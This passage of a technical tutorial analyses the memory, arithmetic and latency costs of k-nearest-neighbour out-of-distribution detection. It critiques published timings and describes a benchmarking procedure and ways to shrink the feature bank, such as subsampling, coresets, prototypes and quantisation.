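The CIFAR-10 bank is about 100 times smaller. It holds 50,000 × 512 = 25.6 million numbers, which occupy 102 MB, and a query takes 25.6 million multiply-adds.

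We can count the network's multiply-adds layer by layer. The usual CIFAR version of ResNet-18 keeps the image at 32 × 32 positions through its first stage. A convolution there combines a 3 × 3 neighbourhood across 64 input channels to produce 64 output channels at each position, which takes 9 × 64 × 64 × 1,024 = 37.7 million multiply-adds. Thirteen of the network's convolutions take this many, and the other layers add 65 million, for a total of about 555 million. The search takes another 25.6 million, an increase of 4.6%.

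The percentage that the search adds to the computation depends on the network as much as on the bank. The ImageNet version of ResNet-18 reduces the image's height and width by a factor of four before the first stage, so it uses only about 37 million multiply-adds on a CIFAR-10 image. The same search would add 69% to that.

Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) give a real example in *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*, which uses OOD scores to find the rotation or scaling that makes an image look most like the training data. For a small residual network trained on handwritten digits, k-NN scoring raised the arithmetic for a batch of 128 by 63%, from 27.8 to 45.3 billion operations. It also increased the model's size from 18.7 to 229.7 MB, even though they stored the features at 16 bits. With a network for three-dimensional shapes, where the stored features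 took up only 7 MB, the arithmetic did not measurably change.

### Why a single query waits for memory

The number of arithmetic operations is a poor guide to how long a single query takes. The processor has to fetch every number in the bank from memory and uses each one for a single multiply-add, which is two operations for every 4 bytes, or 0.5 operations per byte.

Processors can do far more arithmetic than this in the time they take to fetch a byte. The T4, a low-power data-centre GPU, can do 8.1 trillion single-precision operations per second and read 300 GB per second, according to NVIDIA (2019). That is 27 operations per byte, 54 times what the search needs. The arithmetic for an ImageNet query would take 0.65 ms at full speed, but reading the bank takes

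10.5 GB / 300 GB/s = 35 ms

The arithmetic units are therefore idle about 98% of the time. According to NVIDIA's guide, multiplying a matrix by a single vector is always limited by memory.

We can calculate the minimum time for any other device from its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can read data from memory. A CPU's bandwidth depends on the type of memory and the number of channels. One channel of DDR5-4800 makes 4,800 million transfers of 8 bytes per second, or 38.4 GB/s. A typical desktop computer has two channels, and a large server processor can have twelve. The V100 and A100 figures come from Chern and colleagues.

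| Device | Bandwidth (GB/s) | ImageNet bank, 10.5 GB | CIFAR-10 bank, 102 MB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop CPU, two channels | 77 | 137 ms | 1.3 ms |
| T4 GPU | 300 | 35 ms | 0.34 ms |
| Server CPU, twelve channels | 461 | 23 ms | 0.22 ms |
| V100 GPU | 900 | 12 ms | 0.11 ms |
| A100 GPU | 1,555 | 6.7 ms | 0.07 ms |

Later data-centre GPUs read memory several times faster than the A100. At 8,000 GB/s, for example, reading the ImageNet bank would take 1.3 ms. The server CPU in the table has more memory bandwidth than the T4, although Johnson and colleagues wrote in 2017 that GPU memory had 5 to 10 times the bandwidth of CPU memory, so the particular devices are worth checking.

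These times are lower limits, because real programs rarely reach the published bandwidth. Published figures can also differ slightly. NVIDIA's product page lists the T4's bandwidth as more than 320 GB/s, which would cut its ImageNet time to 33 ms. A measured search time well below the limit usually means the test used batches, a smaller bank or fewer bytes per number.

The forward pass depends much less on memory. A ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million weights, which occupy 102 MB, and a convolution reuses each weight at many positions in the image. On average, the network does 160 multiply-adds per weight, while the search does one per stored number. At full speed, a T4 could finish the forward pass in about 1 ms. For a single image, the search's minimum time is therefore 35 times the network's, although the search does only 64% as much arithmetic. The measured ratio is likely to be smaller,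 because a network processing one image at a time runs well below full speed.

Even the CIFAR-10 search is not negligible by this measure. It takes 0.34 ms on a T4, more than twice the 0.14 ms that the network's arithmetic would take at full speed, although the search does less than a twentieth as much arithmetic.

### How batching spreads the reading

When several queries arrive together, the processor can fetch part of the bank once and compare it with all of them before moving on. The reading time stays roughly the same while the arithmetic grows with the batch. The minimum time for a batch of B queries is the larger of the two:

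time ≥ max(bytes in the bank / bandwidth, 2 × n × d × B / operations per second)

This is a simple form of the roofline model, which Chern and colleagues use to predict search speed. For the ImageNet bank on a T4, it gives the following times.

| Batch size | Reading | Arithmetic | Minimum for the batch | Minimum per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 ms | 0.65 ms | 35 ms | 35 ms |
| 10 | 35 ms | 6.5 ms | 35 ms | 3.5 ms |
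| 54 | 35 ms | 35 ms | 35 ms | 0.65 ms |
| 200 | 35 ms | 130 ms | 130 ms | 0.65 ms |

Adding a query to the batch takes almost no extra time up to 54 queries. In batches larger than that, arithmetic sets the limit, and increasing the batch size no longer improves throughput. The 64% figure from the operation count is a fair estimate of the added time only for these larger batches, where the search takes 0.65 ms and the network takes 1 ms.

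Faster arithmetic raises the batch size at which the search stops being limited by memory. NVIDIA's guide gives the V100 a ratio of 139 operations per byte when its matrix units work on 16-bit numbers. In the guide's example, multiplying a large square matrix by a batch of 128 vectors is still limited by memory. With 2,048 features and a large bank, the same formula puts the crossover at about 150 queries.

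Batching improves throughput but increases latency, because early inputs have to wait for later ones. If a system receives 100 inputs per second, the first input in a batch of 54 waits 0.53 seconds before the search begins. A batch of 10 would cut that wait to 0.09 seconds and still reduce the minimum time to 3.5 ms per query. A vehicle that has to check each camera frame as it arrives can't batch its queries, so the relevant figure is the 35 ms in the first row.

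Large batches also need memory for their results. Each query produces 1.28 million distances, which take up 5.1 MB. The bank leaves about 5.5 GB of a T4's 16 GB of memory free, so the distances for roughly 1,000 queries would fill the rest, even before counting the network. Johnson and colleagues avoid this by splitting a batch into tiles and discarding each tile's distances after selecting its neighbours. Chern and colleagues instead reduce the distances to a short list of candidates as they are computed, without writing the full set to memory. Their method is approximate because two true neighbours can be assigned to the same place on the list, which holds only one.

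### Moving data between devices

The times so far assume that the bank is already in the memory of the device that searches it. NVIDIA lists the T4's connection to the rest of the computer at 32 GB/s for both directions combined, so a copy in one direction gets at most about 16 GB/s. At that rate, loading the ImageNet bank takes 0.66 seconds. This hardly matters if it happens once at start-up. But if the bank doesn't fit on the GPU and has to be sent again for every search, the transfer takes 19 times as long as reading it from GPU memory.

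Sending the query to the bank is much faster than sending the bank to the GPU. A 2,048-number feature vector occupies 8 KB and crosses the same connection in about half a microsecond, plus a fixed delay for starting the transfer. A system can therefore run the network on a GPU and search a bank in the computer's main memory. The search is slower there because the CPU has lower bandwidth. A single query takes 137 ms on the desktop machine in the table, or 23 ms on the server.

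Several GPUs can divide the work in two ways, which Johnson and colleagues call replication and sharding. In replication, every GPU holds the whole bank and handles some of the queries. In sharding, every GPU holds part of the bank and handles every query. Replication increases throughput almost in proportion to the number of GPUs, but each query still takes as long as one GPU needs to read the whole bank. Sharding shortens that time, since two A100s could each read half of the ImageNet bank in 3.4 ms. Each would then return the 1,000 nearest neighbours from its half, and a final selection from the 2,000 candidates would find the true k-th distance. Johnson and colleagues note that this extra selection and other fixed overheads make the speed-up from sharding less than proportional to the number of GPUs.

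### The one-off cost of building the bank

Building the bank takes one forward pass per training image. For ImageNet, that is 1,281,167 × 8.18 billion, or about 10,500 trillion operations, which would take 22 minutes on a T4 running at full speed. The CIFAR-10 bank would take about 7 seconds. Actual times are longer, partly because the computer also has to load and decode the images.

For the contrastive ImageNet network that Sun and colleagues trained, building the bank adds less than 0.05% to the arithmetic of training. They trained it for 700 epochs, each a full pass through the training images, and a training step takes about three times the arithmetic of a forward pass alone because it also includes a backward pass. However, any change to the network's weights changes the features, so every retraining requires a new bank and a new threshold.

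If the threshold is set by comparing every ImageNet training image with all the others, the searches take 64% as much arithmetic as the forward passes used to build the bank, or another 14 minutes on the T4. Using 50,000 held-out images instead cuts the search time to about half a minute, but those images also need their own forward passes.

### Growth with the training set

Single-pass detectors store statistics whose size grows only with the number of classes C and the dimension d. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* reports storage and operation counts that illustrate the difference. The table below lists its operation counts per input, converted from batches of 200.

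| Method | Stored numbers | Operations per input | Arithmetic grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0 | about 3,000 | C |
| DART | 9,680 | 1.5 million | d |
| ViM | 2.1 million | 4.3 million | roughly d² |
| MDS++ | 6.2 million | 9.2 billion | roughly C × d² |
| OODD | 1,316 million | 2.6 billion | n × d |
| k-NN, full bank | 2,624 million | 5.2 billion | n × d |

DART, the paper's own method, keeps two running averages at each of several network layers, one for the features of inputs it classifies as ID and one for those it classifies as OOD. OODD stores half of the training features, plus features from recent inputs that look OOD, so it needs about half the storage and arithmetic of the full k-NN search.

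MDS++ stores 6,242,304 numbers: 1,000 class means of 2,048 numbers each and one 2,048 × 2,048 matrix. With ten times as many training images, these statistics would be more accurate but no larger, while the k-NN bank would grow to 105 GB. Above about 2.2 million training images, the k-NN search would also need more arithmetic than MDS++. A T4 can read the MDS++ statistics in less than 0.1 ms, so there is no 35 ms wait for a single query.

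Longer feature vectors, by contrast, favour the k-NN search, because doubling d doubles its arithmetic but roughly quadruples that of a method that uses a full covariance matrix. The search therefore compares best when the features are long and the training set is small. The bank does not have to grow with the training set, though, because n is only the number of vectors the detector keeps. Keeping 1% of the ImageNet features would cut the bank to 105 MB and the T4's minimum reading time to 0.35 ms.

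## Measuring the delay and reading published timings

The limits calculated above leave out selection, software overheads and the network's own inefficiency, so the delay in a particular system has to be measured. In published tests, searching the full feature bank added between 4% and 268% to the total time. Much of that spread comes from differences in test conditions, which some papers report only partially.

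### ImageNet on unstated hardware

Sun and colleagues timed their detector and several others on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, and averaged the times over the test images. The others included GODIN, a variant of ODIN that needs its own training, and Mahalanobis and SSD+, which both measure covariance-scaled distances to the centres of classes or clusters.

| Detector | Time per image | More than MSP |
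|---|---|---|
| MSP, energy, GODIN | 7.04 ms | – |
| ODIN | 7.05 ms | 0.01 ms |
| k-NN, full bank | 10.31 ms | 3.27 ms |
| SSD+ | 28.31 ms | 21.27 ms |
| Mahalanobis | 35.83 ms | 28.79 ms |

The exact Faiss search added 46% to the plain classifier's time. The search time barely depended on k for values below about 1,000.

Sun and colleagues state neither the device nor the batch size, but they almost certainly either searched for many images at once or divided the bank between several devices. Faiss's exact index stores 32-bit numbers, so the bank occupies 10.5 GB. Reading all of it for a single query in 3.27 ms would require a bandwidth of 3,200 GB/s, about twice that of an A100. If they used batches, the 3.27 ms is each image's share of a longer search, and a system that handles one image at a time would take longer per image.

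The ODIN and Mahalanobis times in the table also need careful reading. ODIN needs two forward passes and one backward pass, which cannot fit into an extra 0.01 ms, so the timed version presumably left out the change to the pixels and kept only the temperature scaling. Mahalanobis added nine times as much delay as the k-NN search, although a covariance-scaled distance to 1,000 class means takes less than twice as much arithmetic. The original Mahalanobis method also alters the input and combines several layers, and these steps or slower code may explain part of the difference. The 35.83 ms is therefore a poor estimate of the time the distance calculation alone needs.

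### CIFAR-10 on a T4

Liu and Qin report using a T4 GPU but don't give their batch size. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, MSP took 0.53 ms per image and k-NN took 1.95 ms, an increase of 268%. With a DenseNet, the times were 0.87 ms and 1.86 ms, an increase of 114%.

These percentages are much higher than the 46% on ImageNet, although the CIFAR-10 bank is about 100 times smaller. One reason is that the CIFAR-10 network is 13 times faster, so any fixed delay takes up a larger share of its time. The search was also inefficient. It added 1.42 ms to the ResNet-18's time, but would have added only 0.03 ms if the search time had shrunk in proportion to the bank.

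The DenseNet result suggests that most of the delay came from processing the bank. The DenseNet usually used in OOD research has 342 features, compared with 512 for the ResNet-18, so its bank is a third smaller. Its search was also about a third faster, adding 0.99 ms, whereas a fixed delay for starting the search would not have shrunk. In both tests, the search processed about 70 GB of stored features per second if it handled one image at a time. That is a quarter of the T4's bandwidth and close to that of a desktop CPU. The search may therefore have run on the CPU, which is where Faiss runs unless the user moves the index to a GPU. Two measurements are thin evidence, but they suggest that a better implementation would have made k-NN considerably faster in these tests.

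In the same tests, whether k-NN or the covariance method was faster depended on the dataset. On CIFAR-10 with a contrastive network, SSD+ took 1.12 ms and k-NN 1.93 ms. On ImageNet, SSD+ took 28.31 ms and k-NN 10.47 ms. We would expect a change in this direction, because longer feature vectors make k-NN faster relative to covariance methods, and the ImageNet vectors are four times as long.

Liu and Qin's ODIN times are more plausible than those from ImageNet. ODIN took 2.5 times as long as MSP on the ResNet-18 and 3.5 times as long on the DenseNet, which is about right for three passes. In the text, they mistakenly describe ViM as 0.70 ms slower than fDBD, their own method, which scores an input by its distance from the classifier's decision boundaries. ViM's total time is 0.70 ms, which is only 0.17 ms longer than fDBD's.

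### Copied timings

Liu and Qin also list ImageNet times, in a column headed "Latency". They name the T4 as the device for their latency measurements, but disclose in a footnote that they took every result except those for fDBD and ViM from Sun and colleagues. The k-NN time of 10.31 ms therefore comes from unknown hardware and sits beside an fDBD time measured on a T4.

fDBD took 6.81 ms, less than the 7.04 ms listed for MSP. But fDBD has to run the whole network and then calculate a score, so it cannot really be faster than MSP, which only reads the largest softmax probability from the network's output. The 0.23 ms difference comes from comparing times measured on two test systems.

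Liu and Qin (2023) report the same k-NN time in another paper, *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*. The paper proposes NCI, a score based on how closely a feature vector lines up with the weights of the predicted class. Liu and Qin give a new time for MSP but say in a footnote that they copied the k-NN time.

| Detector | ImageNet time in the fDBD paper | ImageNet time in the NCI paper |
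|---|---|---|
| MSP | 7.04 ms (copied) | 6.85 ms |
| fDBD | 6.81 ms | – |
| NCI | – | 6.84 ms |
| ViM | 9.55 ms | 9.55 ms |
| k-NN, full bank | 10.31 ms (copied) | 10.31 ms (copied) |
| Mahalanobis | 35.83 ms (copied) | – |

Several comparisons are still valid. In Sun and colleagues' test, the full search added 3.27 ms to the classifier's time. In Liu and Qin's CIFAR-10 tests, it added 1.42 or 0.99 ms. On ImageNet with a T4, NCI added no measurable time to the network's, and fDBD probably added none either, because its time was close to the 6.85 ms for MSP.

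k-NN is slower than either of these methods on ImageNet because it has to run the same network and then search, but the size of the gap is unreliable. None of these papers reports a search time measured on a T4. By the limits in the previous section, the search takes at least 0.65 ms per image in large batches and at least 35 ms for a single image, so the 3.5 ms that the table implies could be several times too high or ten times too low.

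The copying was disclosed, but a reader could easily miss the problem because the two sets of network times happen to be close. A footnote is worth looking for whenever a new method appears to be faster than the plain classifier, or when a time matches an older paper's to the hundredth of a millisecond.

### Two newer measurements

*Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger gap. On an RTX 3090, a consumer GPU, k-NN needed about 8.26 ms per image and 20 GiB of storage, while the paper's own method, ClaFR, needed about 0.012 ms and 12 MiB. ClaFR projects the feature vector onto directions calculated from the classifier's weights.

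The storage figure suggests that the bank was stored at 64-bit precision. The ImageNet bank for a ResNet-50 holds 2.62 billion numbers, which take 9.8 GiB at 32 bits and 19.5 GiB at 64 bits. ClaFR's storage also suggests 64-bit precision, since its matrix has at most 2,048 × 1,000 entries, which would fit into 8 MiB at 32 bits. Most networks compute features at 32 bits or fewer, so storing them at 64 bits doubles the memory without adding information.

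They do not give the batch size, but the search must have used batches here too. An RTX 3090 reads memory at about 936 GB/s, so it would need at least 11 ms to read the bank for a single query with 32-bit values, or 22 ms with 64-bit values.

ClaFR's time of 0.012 ms must be for the score alone, without the forward pass, because running a ResNet-50 on one image takes about 8.2 billion operations, which would occupy an RTX 3090 for over 0.2 ms at its full single-precision speed. If the k-NN time also leaves out the network, the search is nearly 700 times slower than ClaFR's score, but a user would see a much smaller difference. For example, if the network took 7 ms, the whole system would take about 15.3 ms per image with k-NN and 7.0 ms with ClaFR, a ratio of 2.2.

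Lindner and colleagues found far smaller increases using an RTX 5080, a newer consumer GPU, and 16-bit features. Their program scores many altered versions of each input, with a budget of 60 network evaluations. The times below are averages over 50 batches and cover the whole procedure for one input, including running the network.

| Data | Network | Time with energy | Increase with k-NN | Extra time |
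|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | small residual network | 0.89 ms | 26% | 0.23 ms |
| EMNIST (letters and digits) | small residual network | 0.90 ms | 21% | 0.19 ms |
| TU Berlin (sketches) | recurrent network | 5.82 ms | 6% | 0.35 ms |
| ModelNet10 (3D shapes) | PointNet++ | 35.84 ms | 4% | 1.43 ms |

The percentage decreases down the table because the networks get slower, even though the extra time in milliseconds rises. On MNIST, the search added 63% to the arithmetic but only 26% to the time, which suggests the GPU performed the search more efficiently than it ran the small network.

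The 4% increase from k-NN on ModelNet10 is too small to trust. In the same test, MSP took 10% less time than energy, although both do only a trivial calculation on the same logits, so differences of a few percent are within the noise. With MSP as the baseline, the increase would be 16%.

The software also made a large difference. A version that combined Euclidean and cosine distances added 50% on MNIST and 81% on EMNIST, partly because the program calculated the two distances separately. For vectors of unit length, one dot product would give both. Switching to Faiss did not speed up the MNIST search, so Lindner and colleagues used their own exhaustive search.

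The Mahalanobis distance, which was very slow in Sun and colleagues' test, added only 3% to 5% in three of these four settings, but 40% on EMNIST. Lindner and colleagues left out the original method's changes to the input because repeating them for every version of an image would take too long.

### How the conditions change the result

Batch size has the largest effect when the bank is big. Liu and Qin measured 6.85 ms for a ResNet-50 on a T4, to which we can add the minimum search times from the previous section. For a single image, the search takes at least 35 ms, which brings the total to about 42 ms, an increase of over 500%. In batches of 54 or more, the search takes at least 0.65 ms per image, so the total could be as low as 7.5 ms, an increase of 9%. These totals assume that the network takes the same time per image in both cases, which is only roughly true. Even so, two careful teams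 could time the same detector on the same GPU and reach opposite conclusions about whether the search matters.

*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* uses batches of 200, which suit a system that processes stored images overnight. Times measured with those batches would not predict the delay for a single camera frame.

The device and the precision matter most for single queries, because they determine how long it takes to read the bank. Storing the ImageNet bank at 64 bits would double that time on an A100 and make the bank too large for a T4's memory.

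Including the forward pass or image loading and decoding in the timings of two detectors adds the same amount to both, which leaves the difference between them unchanged but brings their ratio closer to one. The difference in milliseconds is therefore usually more informative than a percentage or a statement that one method is "700 times faster", though it applies only to the hardware and batch size of the test.

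### The dispute over whether the search is slow

Park, Jung and Teoh (2023), in *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, write that k-NN is "as fast as or faster than most of the other detection methods", citing Sun and colleagues. Liu and Qin write that it causes "a noticeable overhead". The two statements refer to different banks, so they don't necessarily conflict.

Sun and colleagues' ImageNet results include six other detectors. With the full bank, k-NN was faster than Mahalanobis and SSD+ but slower than the other four. With a bank holding a random 1% of the features, k-NN took 7.04 ms, the same as MSP to two decimal places, and was at least as fast as all six. Park and colleagues' description fits only the 1% result. It is fair for their own detector, which uses a 1% bank and multiplies a classifier's confidence by a measure of similarity to the nearest neighbours,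 but it would mislead someone who planned to search the full bank.

Liu and Qin base their statement on the full CIFAR-10 bank, where k-NN took 3.7 times as long as MSP. Sun and colleagues' ImageNet times also support it, since few people would call a 46% increase negligible. But Liu and Qin's ImageNet table includes the copied row for the 1% bank, which shows no overhead. Their objection therefore applies more to a full search, and perhaps to a slow implementation of one, than to nearest-neighbour detection in general.

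Sun and colleagues describe k-NN's speed as comparable to that of the other methods. This is defensible for throughput, where an extra 3.27 ms may not matter. Neither paper reports timings for a batch size of one, which is the case that matters most in Liu and Qin's example of autonomous driving.

### How to time a detector

Published times depend heavily on how the test is run, so anyone choosing between detectors should time them on the hardware that will run the final system. The procedure below takes an afternoon and avoids the problems described above.

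1. Run every detector on the same machine, with the same network, numerical precision and software versions. Time exactly the configuration whose accuracy you measured, including any changes to the input.
2. Load the feature bank before starting the timer, and keep it where the final system will keep it, in GPU memory or in the computer's main memory.
3. Process about 50 batches without recording their times. The first few are often slow because the software is still allocating memory, loading GPU code and choosing the fastest algorithm for each layer.
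4. Make the program wait for the GPU to finish before starting the timer and again before stopping it. In PyTorch, the function torch.cuda.synchronize does this.
5. Time at least 1,000 single inputs. Then repeat the test with the largest batch that the system would use in practice.
6. Report the median and the 99th percentile for single inputs, and the number of inputs per second for large batches.
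7. Time the whole path from input to decision, and separately time the score alone, starting from a feature vector that the network has already computed.
8. Record the peak memory during the test, including the network, the bank and the temporary results.

Step 4 matters because a GPU works independently of the program that controls it. The program queues a task and immediately moves on, so a timer that stops at that point measures only the time taken to queue it. A long search can then appear to take a few microseconds. If the program first waits for the GPU after queuing the network, the timer can also count the network's running time as part of the search.

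The 99th percentile is the time within which 99% of inputs are processed. Suppose that 98 out of 100 images take 10 ms and two take 60 ms because another program was using the memory. The mean is 11 ms and the median is 10 ms, but the 99th percentile is 60 ms. A camera that records 30 frames per second leaves 33 ms per frame, so this system would miss its deadline on 2% of frames even though its mean is only 11 ms. Sun and colleagues, Liu and Qin, and Lindner and colleagues all report averages, so their results cannot show such delays. A thousand runs leave only ten values above the 99th percentile, so a system with strict deadlines needs a longer test.

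Timing the score separately is more reliable than subtracting one total from another. On ModelNet10, random variation between runs was larger than the delay from the search, so the subtraction gave an almost meaningless 4%. The total is still needed because it includes any time spent moving the feature vector between devices and shows whether the extra delay matters to the user.

Timing the score alone can make searching a small bank look faster than it is in practice, because the bank may stay in the processor's cache, a small memory that holds recently used data and is much faster than main memory. At 16 bits per number, the CIFAR-10 bank occupies 51 MB, which fits in the cache of some recent processors. A test that repeats only the search may read the bank from the cache every time, whereas in real use the network's own data would push it out between searches. Running the network before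 each search, but outside the timed part, gives a more realistic result.

Peak memory can be well above the size of the bank of stored features. In Lindner and colleagues' MNIST test, k-NN raised the memory for temporary results from 94 to 134 MB, on top of the 211 MB for the bank. PyTorch's memory counter does not include memory that Faiss allocates, so the total reported by the GPU driver is safer to use.

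A final check is to compare the measured time for a single search with the minimum from the previous section. If the measured time is below the minimum and the bank is too large for the cache, the test may have skipped the synchronisation. If the measured time is more than a few times the minimum, a better implementation may remove much of the delay without changing the detector's scores.

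## Making the search cheaper

A detector can store fewer vectors, store smaller vectors, or keep the full set and search only part of it for each query. Storing fewer vectors is the simplest option and often makes the others unnecessary, so it should come first.

### Keep a random sample

Random subsampling stores the features of a random fraction of the training images, called the sampling ratio, and reduces k in proportion. Sun and colleagues kept 1% of the ImageNet features and cut k from 1,000 to 10. The detection figures below are averages over four OOD sets.

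| Training | Bank | k | FPR95 | AUROC | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | full | 1,000 | 54.68% | 84.37% | 10.31 ms |
| Cross-entropy | 1% | 10 | 54.32% | 84.59% | 7.04 ms |
| Contrastive | full | 1,000 | 38.47% | 90.91% | 10.47 ms |
| Contrastive | 1% | 10 | 39.18% | 90.55% | 7.04 ms |

Average FPR95 changed by less than one percentage point, improving for one network and worsening for the other. The largest change on any single OOD set was 1.4 points. Inference time fell to that of the plain classifier, as expected, since 1% of the original 3.27 ms delay is 0.03 ms.

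The new bank holds about 12,800 vectors and occupies 105 MB. A query takes 26 million multiply-adds, or 0.6% of the ResNet-50's forward pass.

Subsampling works because the distance to the k-th neighbour depends mainly on the ratio k/n. A random 1% sample of the bank keeps about 10 of an input's 1,000 nearest neighbours, so the 10th neighbour in the sample lies about as far away as the 1,000th in the full bank. The density estimate also depends on k and n only through k/n, so it stays the same on average.

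A smaller k makes the estimate noisier. At k = 10, the number of sampled vectors inside the sphere varies by chance around the expected 10, with a standard deviation of about 3. The relative error in the density is roughly 1/√k, which rises from 3% at k = 1,000 to 32% at k = 10. The distance varies much less, because in many dimensions a slightly larger sphere contains many more vectors. If the features locally filled 20 dimensions, a 32% change in the count would correspond to only a 1.4% change in the distance.

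Failing to reduce k along with the bank would be a serious mistake, because with k = 1,000 and about 13 vectors per class, the k nearest neighbours would have to span some 78 classes. The original k also limits how far we can shrink the bank at a constant k/n, because k cannot fall below 1. With Sun and colleagues' values of k, the smallest sampling ratio is 0.1% for ImageNet, 0.5% for CIFAR-100 and 2% for CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, a 10% sample with k = 5 would occupy 10 MB.

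Sampling can also leave some classes with too few vectors. At a ratio of 1%, a class with 1,280 training images has an 18% chance of keeping fewer than ten vectors, in which case the tenth neighbour must come from another class. A class with 100 images has a 37% chance of disappearing from the bank. Sampling the same fraction of every class, with a minimum for rare ones, avoids both problems and takes one extra line of code.

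The evidence for the 1% bank comes from one dataset and one type of network, and does not cover the harder near-OOD sets, SSB-hard and NINCO. Lindner and colleagues also used a subset of the ImageNet features in a test on rotated objects, where their nearest-neighbour score took less than 5% longer than the energy score. They recommend subsampling for larger datasets. A sensible approach is to compare the full bank with 10% and 1% samples on one's own data and keep the smallest that detects as well as the full bank.

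### Choose the sample by coverage

A random sample contains many vectors from crowded regions and may miss small clusters. A coreset is a subset chosen to represent the whole set, here by keeping every stored vector close to a chosen one. Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*, use a coreset in PatchCore, a detector for manufacturing defects. PatchCore stores a feature vector for each small patch of every defect-free training image and flags a new image if any of its patches has a vector far from all the stored ones.

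Finding the best subset is computationally intractable, so PatchCore uses a greedy method. It repeatedly adds the vector farthest from those already chosen until the subset reaches the desired size.

On MVTec AD, a benchmark of photographs of industrial products, the smaller banks of stored features performed almost as well as the full one. The inference times include the network's forward pass.

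| Bank | Image-level AUROC | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.1% | 0.60 s |
| 10% coreset | 99.0% | 0.22 s |
| 1% coreset | 99.0% | 0.17 s |

Coresets also outperformed random samples of the same size and sets of representative vectors learned by optimisation. A small bank was enough partly because the full bank was highly redundant. Fewer than 30% of its vectors were used during testing, compared with nearly 95% of those in the 1% coreset.

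This result may not apply to whole-image features. According to *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026), 200 to 300 training images produce about 200,000 patch vectors. Many of these describe nearly identical pieces of the same product. ImageNet features come from 1.28 million different photographs, and a random 1% of them already works well, so a coreset has less room to improve the results.

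Greedy selection also favours outliers. Suppose 99 of 100 stored vectors lie close together and one, from a mislabelled image, lies far away. A random sample of two contains the outlier 2% of the time, but a greedy sample of two always contains it, so an OOD input that resembles the mislabelled image will look in-distribution. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* averages the distances to nine neighbours to reduce this effect. Because a coreset spreads its vectors evenly over the space, distances to it measure how well the training data covers a region rather than how dense the data is there. The rule of keeping k/n constant therefore doesn't apply, and k has to be chosen again.

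Building a coreset takes longer than drawing a random sample. *LUMIN* (2026), a paper on visual anomaly detection, describes greedy selection as requiring the distance between every pair of vectors, which for ImageNet would mean 1.6 trillion distances. A program can avoid most of this work by recording each vector's distance to its nearest chosen vector and updating it after each choice. Choosing 1% of the vectors then takes 1% as many distances. Each step must still read the whole bank, which takes at least 35 ms on a T4, so the 12,800 steps would take at least 7.5 minutes. Roth and colleagues shorten the process by randomly projecting the vectors to fewer dimensions during selection.

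*Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) points out that the standard method collects every candidate vector before choosing which to keep, so building the bank takes enough memory to hold them all, even if the final bank is small. It proposes a version with bounded memory. Random sampling doesn't need this change because it can be done in a single pass through the data.

A random sample is therefore the better starting point for whole-image features. A coreset is worth trying when the training data contains many near-duplicates, such as patches or video frames, or small clusters that can't be identified from the class labels.

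Extreme features can also make detection worse with a full bank. In *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) limit each entry of the stored vectors to a range around its mean, whose width is set from a percentile of the training data. On iNaturalist, this cut the k-NN detector's FPR95 by 5.65 points. But the number and size of the vectors stay the same, so the method saves neither time nor memory. The k-NN detector took 258 seconds to process five OOD sets before the change and 263 seconds after it.

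### Replace examples with class centres

A detector can store the mean feature vector of each class, often called a prototype, instead of selected training examples. It then measures the distance to the nearest prototype. For ImageNet, 1,000 prototypes occupy 8.2 MB. The search no longer grows with the training set, so the detector becomes a single-pass method.

In the earlier two-feature example, the ID input P is 0.059 from the mean of class A, and the OOD input Q is 0.253 from it. Two prototypes therefore separate these inputs as well as the six stored examples did.

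Prototypes fail when a class has several distinct forms. Suppose that A1 and B3, which point in very different directions, belong to the same class. Their mean is (0.62, 0.62). The OOD input Q is 0.18 from this mean, while A1 and B3 are both 0.48 from it, so Q looks more typical of the class than its own members do. Using several cluster centres per class would help, but ten centres for each ImageNet class would occupy 82 MB, not much less than the random 1% sample.

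Lindner and colleagues tested both approaches in their work on reorienting images. With handwritten digits, replacing the examples with prototypes reduced the total size of the network and stored features from 229.7 to 18.8 MB and the added time from 26% to 4%. A nearest-neighbour score gave the best accuracy on three of their four main datasets, and a prototype score did so on the fourth, hand-drawn sketches. They measured classification accuracy after reorienting the image, so the result is only indirect evidence about OOD detection.

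### Search only the predicted class

Another way to shorten the search is to compare the input only with training examples of the class the network predicts. On ImageNet, this would reduce the number of comparisons by a factor of about 1,000, but all the vectors would still have to stay in memory.

The program achieves this saving only if it skips the other classes. Lindner and colleagues' version calculates the distance to every stored vector and then discards the distances for other classes. On handwritten digits, it added 32% to the time, compared with 26% for an ordinary search. They note that a custom operation could avoid calculating the unnecessary distances. Storing the vectors in class order makes this easy, because each class then occupies one continuous block. Batching helps less than in a full search, since inputs with different predicted classes need different blocks.

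The approach also makes the detector depend on the classifier's accuracy. The ResNet-50 that Sun and colleagues trained with cross-entropy classified 75% of ImageNet test images correctly, so a quarter of ID inputs would be compared with the wrong class and might appear too distant. To keep accepting 95% of ID inputs, the builder would have to loosen the threshold and so accept more OOD inputs. Flagging misclassified images may be useful, but it is a different task from OOD detection.

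### Store smaller vectors

Storing the numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 halves the memory and the reading time, with almost no loss of accuracy. A 16-bit floating-point number has a rounding error of at most about 0.05%, so rounding a vector of length 1 moves it, and changes any distance to it, by at most about 0.0005. The program should still add up the products at 32 bits, because rounding errors would otherwise accumulate in a sum of 2,048 terms.

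An 8-bit scalar quantiser goes further and rounds each entry to one of 256 evenly spaced values, which cuts the memory to a quarter. The spacing depends on the range of the entries, so a few extreme ones make the rounding coarser for all the others. Douze and colleagues also describe 6-bit and 4-bit versions.

Principal component analysis (PCA) shortens the feature vectors by keeping only their coordinates along the directions in which the training features vary most. Reducing each vector from 2,048 numbers to 256 makes both the bank and the distance calculations eight times smaller, though projecting each query adds a small, fixed amount of work.

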